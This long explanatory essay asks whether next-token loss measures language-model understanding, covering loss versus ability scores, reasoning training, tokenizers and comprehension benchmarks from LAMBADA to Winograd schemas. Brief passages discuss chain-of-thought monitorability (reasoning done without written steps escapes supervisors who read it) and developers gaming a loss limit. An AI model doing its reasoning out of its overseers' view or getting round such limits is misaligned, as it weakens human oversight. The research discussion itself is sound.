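GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet their ability scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 predicts better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The three Claude models have the same loss to three decimal places (0.279), yet the last scores over 10 points more than the first. Losses can be compared only within a company, because each company measures loss on its own text, so the Claude models' lower loss does not show that they predict better than GPT-4.5.

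Post-training accounts for most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to write out a long chain of thought before answering, where they can break a problem into steps, check a result and start again. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did not have this training.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's test score without changing its published loss. Suppose a base model attempts a mathematics problem 100 times and gets it right in five attempts, all of which involved checking the intermediate results. The developer rewards those five attempts, and training makes similar steps more probable. After many rounds on many problems, the model routinely checks its work and gets 60 attempts out of 100 right. The published loss stays the same because the developer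 measured it on the base model, using text the model didn't write.

Measuring the loss again after post-training would not fix this. The loss scores a model's predictions one token at a time on a fixed text, so the model cannot write out any reasoning first. A mathematics benchmark scores the final answer, and the model can write out reasoning of any length before giving it.

The figures don't show whether reinforcement learning adds understanding or makes better use of what is already there. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) favours the second view, describing reasoning training as unlocking pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. If so, loss may be closer to a measure of competence and the test score closer to a measure of performance. GPT-4o would then be like a student who knows the material but has never learned to show her working. Alternatively, learning to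 check and revise one's work may be part of understanding a subject, in which case o3 understands more. An ability-based account would tend to support this view, since o3 succeeds in more cases.

Kaplan's figures don't show that loss is uninformative. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, the only other OpenAI model in the table without reasoning training, and scores 10 points higher. Lower loss also goes with higher scores much more consistently among Anthropic's recent models than among its earlier ones. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven Claude models from June to November 2026, with losses from 0.250 down to 0.225 and scores from 169.9 up to 186.3. In 20 of the 21 pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. Three of the seven were unreleased internal models. All seven date from the same six months, so their post-training was probably more alike than that of GPT-4o and o3.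 Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Researchers can sometimes predict benchmark accuracy without using loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted it directly from the training budget. They found that, with a fixed ratio of training tokens to model parameters, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular benchmarks. This direct method extrapolated better than the earlier approach, which used loss as an intermediate step.

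Models with equal loss can also differ in ability for reasons unrelated to reasoning training. Hong Liu, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues showed this in 2022 in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained small networks on simplified datasets for which they knew the lowest achievable loss, and compared networks that had reached it. Performance on later tasks still varied with how long training continued after the loss stopped falling, the size of the network and the training algorithm.

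Liu and colleagues found that the networks that did better were in "flatter" regions, where small changes to a network's internal numbers barely affected the loss. They also proved, for an artificial language, that the flattest of the networks with the lowest loss does well on the later task. Their setting was far simpler than a modern chatbot's training, but their results show that networks that predict equally well can have learned different things. The same would have been true of LOOK-UP and EQUATION if their scores had matched.

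### Reasoning without written steps

Loss seems to track one kind of reasoning more closely than it tracks test scores in general. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that OpenAI models built on base models with lower perplexity were better at solving problems when they had to answer without writing a chain of thought. They were interested in safety, because people who supervise a model by reading its written reasoning cannot see steps that it doesn't write down.

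The finding makes sense given what loss measures. To predict the next token of a program, a network has to do any necessary computation internally before it outputs that token. If a line of code prints the total of a list, predicting the printed number requires adding up the list in a single pass through the network. Answering a question without written steps also requires the network to work out the answer internally. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence and also reports a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and later ability without a chain of thought.

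Unwritten reasoning depends on a network's architecture as well as its perplexity. Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve it, such as looping, where the network passes its data through the same layers several times and so does more computation for each token.

METR's researchers have used a similar distinction to explain why the ability indices did not bend in 2026. Techkoll reports that they suggest models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens as well as in how well they predict. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss stays almost level, and it raises the indices because models can write at length on the tests. On this hypothesis, OpenAI's progress from 2024 to 2025 came mostly from written reasoning that became longer and better, and a larger part of its progress in 2026 came from pretraining. METR published the idea as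 a preliminary note. A direct test would be to plot scores without written reasoning over time and check whether they bend at the same point as the loss.

### How far ability rises at a fixed loss

Kaplan's comparisons involve a handful of models that he selected to make a point. In November 2026 Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, looked for the same effect in a larger group. He used 19 reasoning models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the networks, so he could measure their base models' losses himself. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged in size from 8 billion to 1 trillion adjustable values. He then fitted the equation

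ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c estimates how much higher a model would score if it came out a year later on a base model with the same loss. Ivanov's estimate is 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best open-weight score rose by about 13.3 points a year. Ability at a fixed loss therefore rose about half as fast as the best open-weight score (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%).

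The equation fits well, with an R² of 0.90, so loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in the 19 scores. But 19 models is a small sample, and many of them share a developer or a base model. Restricting the analysis to one company's models changed the estimate more than Ivanov's other checks did, though the 52% figure stayed inside the error bars. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models such as GPT and Claude.

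The release date is a proxy for everything other than the loss that changed over time. These changes likely include better reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought, training aimed at the benchmarks in the index, and contamination, which is the leaking of test questions into training data. The last two would raise scores without improving understanding. The 6.9 points are therefore an estimate of how much measured ability rises for reasons not reflected in the loss, and some of that rise may not be real ability.

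Ivanov's footnote gives an extreme example of how loss can fail to reflect ability. A hypothetical model is very capable but never writes the letter Z, so it gives a probability of 0 to every token that contains one. Because −ln 0 is infinite, a single "zebra" in the test text makes its loss and perplexity infinite. The model could still prove theorems and write working software using words without a Z.

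A milder version of the same quirk would be harder to notice. If the model gave each of those tokens a probability of one in a billion, each would add about 20.7 to the total loss. With one such token in every thousand, the average loss would rise by about 0.02, roughly the size of the improvement OpenAI made in a year before 2026.

Developers have more practical ways to raise a model's loss without harming the finished product. 机器之心 lists several that Kaplan describes, including changing how training adjustments shrink towards the end of pretraining, adding other training goals, and testing on data in an unfamiliar format. His concern is that a company might use them to get around a limit on loss. They also make loss a less reliable basis for comparing models, since two equally able models may differ in loss for any of these reasons.

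### Tokenizers and test text

Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, changes the loss even if the predictions are equally good. In the earlier example, "I really like chocolate", the last three words had probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.20. A different tokenizer might split "chocolate" into "choc", with a probability of 0.25, and "olate", with a probability of 0.80. The whole word still has a probability of 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and the negative logarithms still sum to 4.605. But dividing that sum by four tokens instead of three lowers the loss from 1.535 to 1.151 and the perplexity from 4.64 to 3.16.

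For this reason, the notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warn against comparing perplexities across vocabularies. The usual remedy is to divide the total log loss by the number of characters or bytes in the text, which does not depend on the tokenizer. Ivanov applied a correction of this kind to his 19 models.

OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, roughly doubling the vocabulary, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary generally produces fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.859 under the old one, and part of the flat stretch after GPT-4 would be due to the tokenizer change. But the change can't explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3, because both use the newer tokenizer.

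The choice of test text is another problem. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train with a greater emphasis on code. A model might therefore improve faster on this test than in general. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues had already argued in *Paloma* (2023) against relying on a single body of held-out text, and built a benchmark that reports perplexity separately for 546 domains of English and code.

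Ivanov checked whether the choice of text mattered by measuring his models' losses on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, using only text that appeared after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the main result barely changed whichever he used. Losses on individual datasets correlated less strongly. This is good evidence that code can stand in for other text when comparing open-weight models, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's private codebase, which may be atypical.

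Ord also suspects that the long plateau and steep fall in OpenAI's graph are an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. The fall could plausibly be real. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of research. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, according to a METR update described by Techkoll. Since Anthropic used different text, a fault in OpenAI's test data could not have caused the faster fall in Anthropic's loss.

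If Ord is right, the argument from timing is much weaker, because there may have been no sudden improvement in prediction for the ability indices to reflect. Kaplan's and Ivanov's comparisons would still hold, since neither depends on when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly.

### People against language models

Measuring how well people predict text is an obvious way to test whether better prediction means better understanding. Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues did this in their 2022 paper *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*. In one experiment, participants read passages of internet text and guessed each next token, and the researchers counted how often the guesses were correct.

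Perplexity was harder to measure, because nobody can write down a probability for each of the 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary. The researchers instead showed participants two candidate tokens, one of them the real continuation, and asked how likely each was to be the right one. They estimated perplexity from many such judgements. On both measures, people did worse than even small models such as GPT-3 Ada.

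Ada could not hold a sensible conversation for long, and few people would say that it understood those passages better than the participants did. So a system can predict text better than a person while understanding it less. Much of the loss comes from details that readers ignore, such as whether a comma comes next, which of two synonyms the author picked or how a web page formats its dates. Ada had learned how often such details occur from billions of words of text.

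The participants may also have done badly for reasons unrelated to what they understood. They had little practice at guessing tokens, and people are not used to stating their expectations as precise probabilities. A reader who knows exactly what a sentence will mean can easily guess the wrong word. The same readers might well have beaten Ada at naming the culprit on the last page of Sutskever's detective novel, but that one word would hardly have changed their average.

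## Tests that read understanding from next-word probabilities

A model can have a low average loss and still fail on the few words that take understanding to predict, so some researchers choose in advance which words to score. They pick places where the right prediction depends on a particular skill, such as following a story or working out where a piano is after someone turns round, and examine the model's probabilities there. The culprit's name in Sutskever's detective novel would be an example.

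### LAMBADA

*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) presents 10,022 short passages from unpublished novels. In each one, a reader can guess the last word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. In one passage, the narrator has escaped a stifling kitchen and is eating a breakfast of buttered toast and fruit under a tree, with clean, cold water to drink. The last sentence begins "It almost made up for the lack of", and the missing word is "coffee". Hundreds of nouns could finish that sentence on its own, but the description of the breakfast rules out most of them.

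The researchers first dropped any passage whose last word was easy to predict for one of four simple language models. Then two people in turn had to guess the word exactly from the whole passage. Finally, other people saw only the last sentence, and the researchers kept the passage if ten of them failed to guess the word. About one candidate passage in 25 passed.

None of the language models that Paperno and colleagues tested guessed more than 0.1% of the words correctly. On unfiltered passages from the same novels, the best model guessed 22%. Part of this gap came from the selection, which had removed passages that similar models predicted easily. But even picking a random capitalised word from the passage scored 7%, because almost half of the answers are names. Scores rose within a few years, and OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 got 76% of the words right without seeing any examples.

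A high score shows that a model uses information from before the last sentence. It is weaker evidence that the model follows the story, because in more than 80% of the passages the answer appears earlier in the text. In one passage, Gabriel, Heather and Flannery speak in that order, and the reader has to name the next speaker, who is Gabriel. A rule that picks whoever has been silent longest would get this right without any understanding of the conversation. Correct answers are harder to attribute to such a rule in passages like the breakfast scene, where nobody has mentioned coffee, but these passages are a minority.

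### Minimal pairs

A more precise test uses a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in one small respect, making one acceptable and the other not. The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The best-known collection for English grammar is BLiMP (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, generated from templates written by linguists. One of its simplest contrasts is between "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim".

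Suppose a model reads "The" and then gives the following words these probabilities:

| Next word | "The cats annoy Tim" | "The cats annoys Tim" |
|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| annoy / annoys | 0.0004 | 0.00002 |
| Tim | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Product | 8 × 10^-10 | 6 × 10^-11 |

The grammatical sentence is about 13 times as probable, so the model passes. Both probabilities are tiny, and many ungrammatical sentences made of more common words would have higher ones, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on how rare its words are. The test therefore compares two sentences that share almost all their words, so that word rarity affects both equally.

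The last word can still change the result. If the model had given "Tim" a probability of 0.05 after "annoys", the ungrammatical sentence would have had the higher probability (10^-9 against 8 × 10^-10), even though the right verb was 20 times as probable as the wrong one. Some researchers therefore compare only the probabilities of the two verbs. Warstadt and colleagues found that the choice of method changed some individual results, but that the methods broadly agreed over many sets of pairs.

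GPT-2, the strongest model in the 2019 comparison, got 81.5% of the sentence pairs right. Individual people agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. A model that used only counts of five-word sequences scored 61%, so counts of neighbouring words are not enough to do well. Other pairs test whether a model follows a grammatical rule or a shortcut. In "The sisters who met Cheryl bake", the verb has to agree with "sisters", but a system that matches the verb to the nearest noun will choose "bakes". GPT-2 still beat chance on sentences with a distracting noun like "Cheryl", but its accuracy was 22 percentage points lower than on sentences without one.

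A model can score well on one kind of pair without having learned the rule behind it. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", the word "what" stands for the thing found, so "find" needs no object. If "that" replaces "what", "find" needs an object. The models mostly gave the correct sentence a higher probability when the incorrect one had "what" and an extra object, but failed to when the incorrect one had "that" and no object. Someone who knew the rule would have noticed both errors. Warstadt and colleagues therefore advise testing a grammatical concept with several kinds of pair before concluding that a model has learned it.

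*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP because its templates often yield implausible sentences with little variety in structure. The lack of variety is the more serious problem, because a thousand pairs from one template largely repeat the same test and provide far less evidence than a thousand varied pairs would. The implausible sentences still allow a fair comparison. "Sam ran around some glaciers" is odd, for example, but its ungrammatical partner is equally odd.

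### Pairs that test knowledge of the world

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, adapted the method to test whether models know how ordinary things work. A single pair of sentences would not do. A model can learn that foxes chase rabbits more often than rabbits chase foxes by counting sentences. EWoK therefore combines two contexts with two possible conclusions:

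- The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left. / Ali turns right.
- The piano is right of Ali. / The piano is left of Ali.

If a piano is in front of Ali and Ali turns left, the piano ends up on Ali's right. If Ali turns right, it ends up on Ali's left. For full marks, the model must give "The piano is right of Ali" a higher probability after the left turn than after the right turn, and "The piano is left of Ali" a higher probability after the right turn than after the left. Getting only one comparison right earns half a point. A model that ignores the context can't score higher by assigning a higher probability to the conclusion that is more common in general.

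This scoring rule is more lenient than it looks. Leave aside the words that the two conclusions share, and suppose a model gives "right" and "left" these probabilities:

| Context | "right" | "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Ali turns left | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Ali turns right | 0.55 | 0.35 |

"Right" is more probable after the left turn than after the right turn (0.60 against 0.55), and "left" is more probable after the right turn than after the left turn (0.35 against 0.30), so the model gets full marks. But after Ali turns right, "right" is still more probable than "left" (0.55 against 0.35), so the model would usually put the piano on the wrong side if it had to finish the story. Full marks show that the context moved the probabilities in the correct direction, but they don't show that the model knows where the piano is.

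Even so, the best of 20 open models scored 0.80, against 0.95 for people. The models did best on social interactions, such as whether a polite person is respecting or insulting someone, averaging 0.86. They did worst on spatial relations like the piano's position, averaging 0.62, while people scored 0.96. Swapping in different names, objects and places changed two models' scores by up to 7 points, although the right answers stayed the same. Many people also wrongly accepted that a bakery north of someone would be to the south once that person turned round.

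These were open models available in 2024, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the 15-point gap does not show how large the gap would be for the best models of 2026. Running the same test on those models is often difficult because the experimenter needs the probability of a sentence she has chosen, and companies with closed models may not provide it. OpenAI, for example, stopped providing such probabilities for one version of GPT-3.5 in 2023.

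### Probabilities and prompted answers

Researchers can also ask the model a question and read its answer. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared the two methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, the study that proposed identifying a model's competence with its probabilities. For example, in a direct test, researchers give the model the opening "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. In a prompted test, they quote the opening, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the answer. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities in both tests.

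Hu and Levy compared direct measurement of word probabilities with prompting on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing a sensible ending ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview") and recognising grammatical sentences. Direct measurement nearly always did as well as prompting or better. Models also judged grammar better when the prompt showed both sentences of a pair than when it showed one at a time. The further a prompt's question was from plain next-word prediction, the less the prompted results agreed with the direct ones. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about language is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

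Ivanova and colleagues found the same for world knowledge. When asked to rate how plausible each combination was from 1 to 5, some models gave the same number every time. With ties counted as failures, MPT-7B scored 2% on the ratings, though its probabilities were about as good as those of the leading models.

Developmental psychologists call extra difficulties like these "task demands", and they can make a child fail a test of an ability she has. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tests whether these demands hurt the performance of weak models more than strong ones, as they do for younger children compared with older ones.

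They posed the same problems in an easier and a harder form. For LAMBADA, they measured the probability of the missing word directly in the easier form and put the passage inside a question about what comes next in the harder one. For BLiMP, they compared the probabilities of two sentences in the easier form and asked the model which sentence was more grammatical in the harder one. They also used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. In the easier form, the model only had to give $1.50 a higher probability than $3, while in the harder form it had to produce the solution.

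Models did worse on the harder forms, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. A graph of prompted scores against model size can therefore make an ability seem to appear at a certain size, even though smaller models already had some of it but could not handle the question. The result also suggests that prompting is less unfair to today's large chatbots than it was to the models of 2023.

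Hu and Frank regard the form with fewer demands as a purer measure of the ability, not simply a more lenient test. This is persuasive for knowledge of grammar, which people use constantly without answering questions about it, but less so for the coat puzzle. Someone who can pick $1.50 over $3 but can't work out the answer unaided has only part of the skill, and the missing part matters on an ability-based account of understanding.

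### The dispute over grammatical judgements

Researchers writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) reached opposite conclusions from the same test sentences because they used different methods. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 whether each of 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, was grammatically correct. They asked each model about each sentence ten times. Eighty people judged the same sentences.

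The models were right 57% of the time, barely better than guessing, and 75% of their answers were "yes". The GPT-3 version davinci3 said "yes" 89% of the time and was right 56% of the time, which means it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and rejected only about 16% of the ungrammatical ones. When asked about the same sentence again, the models changed their answer roughly one time in five. Dentella and colleagues argued that a speaker who has learned a rule applies it consistently, and that models, which don't get tired or distracted, should be at least as consistent as people.

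Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tested whether the models knew what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether they knew grammar. They wrote a partner for each sentence to form minimal pairs and measured the probabilities the models gave to each. The two GPT-3 models now scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another, as in "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later". That sentence lacks a verb for the athlete, but many readers don't notice. People scored 47% on sentences of this kind. Across the test sentences, the more a model favoured a sentence over its partner, the more people accepted it.

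Hu and colleagues also found that people had to press one of two keys, while the models could answer freely. When the models received the same instructions as the people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of the four models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then judged the sentences more accurately than people did, while the two older models stayed near chance. Some of the answer key was also open to dispute. It marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as wrong, but 43% of participants thought it was fine.

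Dentella and colleagues measured whether a model could judge a single sentence's grammar correctly and consistently, while Hu and colleagues measured whether it assigned higher probability to grammatical sentences than to near-identical ungrammatical ones. The second task gives the model some help, because the experimenter supplies the comparison. Without one, a low probability could reflect either bad grammar or just unusual words.

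Much of the instability arises because a chatbot on its default settings picks its answer at random according to its probabilities. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 every time, two answers in a row will differ 21% of the time (2 × 0.88 × 0.12), though nothing inside the model has changed. Those probabilities are still wrong if the sentence is plainly ungrammatical, and someone who relies on the answers will still get inconsistent ones.

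Hu and colleagues have the stronger argument that these models had learned English grammar, since it is hard to see how a model could favour the right sentence in nearly every pair otherwise. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) takes a similar view. The critics have continued to test newer systems. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, concluded that larger models do better than smaller ones but still worse than people. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, asked models about what sentences mean rather than about grammar.

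Gary Lupyan, who worked on the reply, has since noted in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) that a base model's probabilities distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, although the model can't explicitly judge which is which. In his preliminary tests, the ability to separate grammar from meaning emerged after a small amount of further training that included no examples of grammatical judgements. Some critics fault language models for failing to draw a sentence's syntax tree. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old uses language very well but can't draw one either, or explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical.

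### Surprisal and rereading

Psychologists use the same probabilities to study human readers. A word's surprisal is the loss on that word alone, measured in bits (−log₂ p). A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. According to surprisal theory, the more surprising a word is, the harder it is to process. If surprisal fully explained processing difficulty, prediction would explain much of what readers do when they comprehend a sentence.

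Garden-path sentences are a demanding test of the theory because they lead readers into a wrong interpretation. An example is "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial." Most readers first assume that the suspect sent the file to someone. When they reach "deserves", they realize that someone sent the file to the suspect. Adding "who was" before "sent" removes the ambiguity without changing the meaning.

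Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read garden-path sentences, unambiguous versions of them, and ordinary prose. They took surprisal estimates from 409 language models and model versions. For each one, they used the ordinary prose to estimate how reading changed with each extra bit of surprisal. They then used that rate to predict the effect of the ambiguity in the garden-path sentences, and compared the prediction with the observed effect. The averages below cover three types of garden-path sentence, and the critical word is the one that reveals the mistake, such as "deserves".

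| Effect of the ambiguity | Readers | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the critical word, when the eyes then moved forward | +17 ms | +12 ms |
| Rate of looking back from the critical word | +92% | +8% |
| Time before getting past the critical word, when readers looked back | +313 ms | +29 ms |
| The same measure for the word after it | +584 ms | +29 ms |

Surprisal accounted fairly well for the short delay when readers carried on, but for very little of the looking back and rereading. Timkey and colleagues suggest that predictability affects how quickly people recognise a word, and perhaps how easily they fit it into the sentence when reading goes smoothly. Rereading would then come from a separate process that begins when the word doesn't fit.

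A steeper conversion rate would not explain the delay. The highest plausible rate for rereading time was 12.4 ms per bit, and the largest surprisal that the relevant model gave to any word in the experimental sentences was 25 bits. Even if the ambiguity had added all 25 bits, the predicted delay would be 25 × 12.4 = 310 ms, well below 584 ms. Replacing the straight line with a curve would not help either. With GPT-2's estimates, words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits led to an average of 802 ms in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences, and no rule that depends on surprisal alone can give both figures.

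The experiment tested prediction as a theory of human comprehension. It does not show that language models fail to comprehend, because nobody asked the models who received the file. Their probabilities were used only to estimate how predictable each word was, and a model that gave "deserves" a fairly high probability may have interpreted the sentence correctly. The result does mean that human comprehension involves processing that next-word probabilities don't reflect. A model could therefore match a reader's expectations for every word without doing anything like that processing.

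Researchers disagree about what readers are doing when they look back. Timkey and colleagues think readers are repairing the sentence's structure. *Retracing the garden-path* (2024) found no sign that readers target the parts that would help with a repair, and proposes that they are more often confirming an interpretation than revising it.

Another possibility is that models are less surprised than people because they can keep more interpretations open at once, a hypothesis set out in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026). If so, a model limited to fewer interpretations should behave more like a reader. The eye-movement study included ten models that could track between one and 1,000 sentence structures at a time, and the mismatch in rereading remained at every limit. The models with more parameters and more training data were better predictors but matched the readers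 less well, because they predicted smaller garden-path effects.

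## Comprehension benchmarks and the shortcuts found in them

Most claims that a model understands what it reads are based on its answers to questions. In a comprehension benchmark, as in a school reading test, the model answers questions about passages it is given, and its answers are marked. These benchmarks often have thousands of questions.

To build a comprehension benchmark, researchers choose texts, such as Wikipedia articles or photo captions, and usually pay people online to write questions and answers about them. Other people then answer a sample of the questions to provide a human score for comparison. In the benchmarks of the 2010s, researchers typically also divided the questions into a large training set, which developers used to adjust their models, and a smaller test set. A model can't pass such a test by memorising the training answers. But the writers of both sets followed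 the same instructions, and if they had a habit that reveals answers, a model can learn this regularity, which researchers call a shortcut, from the training set and use it on the test set.

### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test that he hoped would leave no room for shortcuts. Its best-known example is a pair of sentences:

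- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

A model is given two sentences, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too small," and has to identify what "it" refers to in each. The answer is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, call such a pair a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In his 1972 example, town councillors refuse angry demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence, or because "they" advocate it.

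The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random. Any trick that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the noun nearest to the pronoun, gives the same answer to both sentences and so has a 50% chance of being right. A program can do better only if its answer depends on whether the word is "big" or "small".

A program might still work out what a pronoun refers to without understanding the sentence, so Levesque and colleagues ruled out some sentence pairs. If a sentence says that women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, "they" must be the women, since pills can't be pregnant. If a sentence says that a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can guess "racecar" because that word often appears near "fast". Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck removes the clue.

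Once such pairs were removed, they argued, even a huge collection of English text would not help much. In another of their schemas, Joan thanks Susan for the help she had "given" or "received". The names don't show who "she" is, and the two verbs turn up in similar contexts, yet changing the verb changes whom "she" refers to. They thought it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of "feared" and "advocated" could switch the answer in Winograd's example. A reader has to know why officials refuse permits, and using such background knowledge is what they meant by thinking. They acknowledged that a large body of text would help if someone had posted the answers on the Web.

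No system passed the test for several years. Ernest Davis wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour, and the collection researchers used most had 273 sentences. At a contest in 2016, the best system scored 58% on a preliminary round of pronoun problems, mostly taken from books. The organisers awarded no prize and never held the second round, according to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

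Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, describe how quickly systems improved. In May 2019 Kocijan's own system got 72.5% of the 273 sentences right, and that November a system from Keisuke Sakaguchi's group got 90.1%. People score between 92% and 96%. Both systems were networks pretrained on a large amount of text and then trained further on pronoun problems. Sakaguchi's group had paid online workers to write about 44,000 of these problems, many of which broke Levesque's rules. In 2020 GPT-3 reached 88.3% without training specifically for the task.

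Levesque and colleagues were largely right that simple word associations would not be enough to pass the test. Kocijan and colleagues report that such associations give away the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs more often than trees. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only 57%. But a pretrained network predicts from the whole sentence rather than just pairs of words, and a great deal of text describes things that are too big to fit into other things. The designers underestimated how much a system could learn by predicting text.

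Two of the designers, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, are among those who declared the challenge defeated. They and their co-authors concluded that solving Winograd schemas does not demonstrate common-sense reasoning. Part of their evidence comes from Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who attributed much of the progress to lenient scoring, leftover clues and knowledge leaked from the training text. Marking the two sentences of a pair separately is lenient because a model that always answers "the trophy" gets half marks, when it would get none if it had to answer both correctly. Scores fell significantly when Elazar's group corrected for these problems. However, the group studied models trained specifically for the task, so its analysis doesn't cover a result like GPT-3's.

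Kocijan and colleagues also argue that the test was too narrow. People use the fact that a large object won't go into a small container to pack a van, fit a picture on a page and follow a story, as well as to interpret pronouns, but a model trained on pronoun problems may be able to use it only for those problems. The schemas also barely cover whole areas of common sense, such as what one person thinks another person knows. The designers had assumed that a machine would need common sense for the task because people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for one type of sentence without dealing with understanding at all.

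These are good reasons to think that a score of 90% was weak evidence of common sense, but they are not evidence that the models lacked it. As evidence of that lack, Kocijan and colleagues pointed to the nonsensical answers that language models of the time often gave to everyday questions. Current models make such mistakes far less often. Kocijan and colleagues recommend longer tasks with free-form answers, which are much harder to mark.

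### Experiments that exposed shortcuts

Experts wrote the Winograd schemas, but larger benchmarks relied on thousands of paid online workers. Between 2017 and 2019, several research groups showed how much these workers' writing habits revealed about the correct answers.

One popular task was natural language inference, in which a model is given a premise and classifies a hypothesis as definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. For the SNLI benchmark, workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker's false hypothesis was that she is not taking money for any of her sticks.

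Suchin Gururangan and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, there was no way to work out which hypotheses followed from them, and guessing would have scored about 34%. The classifier got 67% of the SNLI questions right, and about 53% on MultiNLI, a more varied benchmark. Workers had often written false hypotheses by adding a word such as "no" or "nobody", and true ones by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The researchers then retested three leading models on the questions their classifier had got wrong. One model's accuracy fell from 86.5% on the full SNLI test to 72.7% on these questions. The models had therefore learned something beyond the shortcuts, but less than their scores on the full test suggested.

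In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested systems on SQuAD, a benchmark of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A system answers each question by picking out words from the paragraph, and SQuAD's main score, F1, measures how much those words overlap with a reference answer. Jia and Liang ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, they added that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A system that had correctly answered "John Elway" then answered "Jeff Dean".

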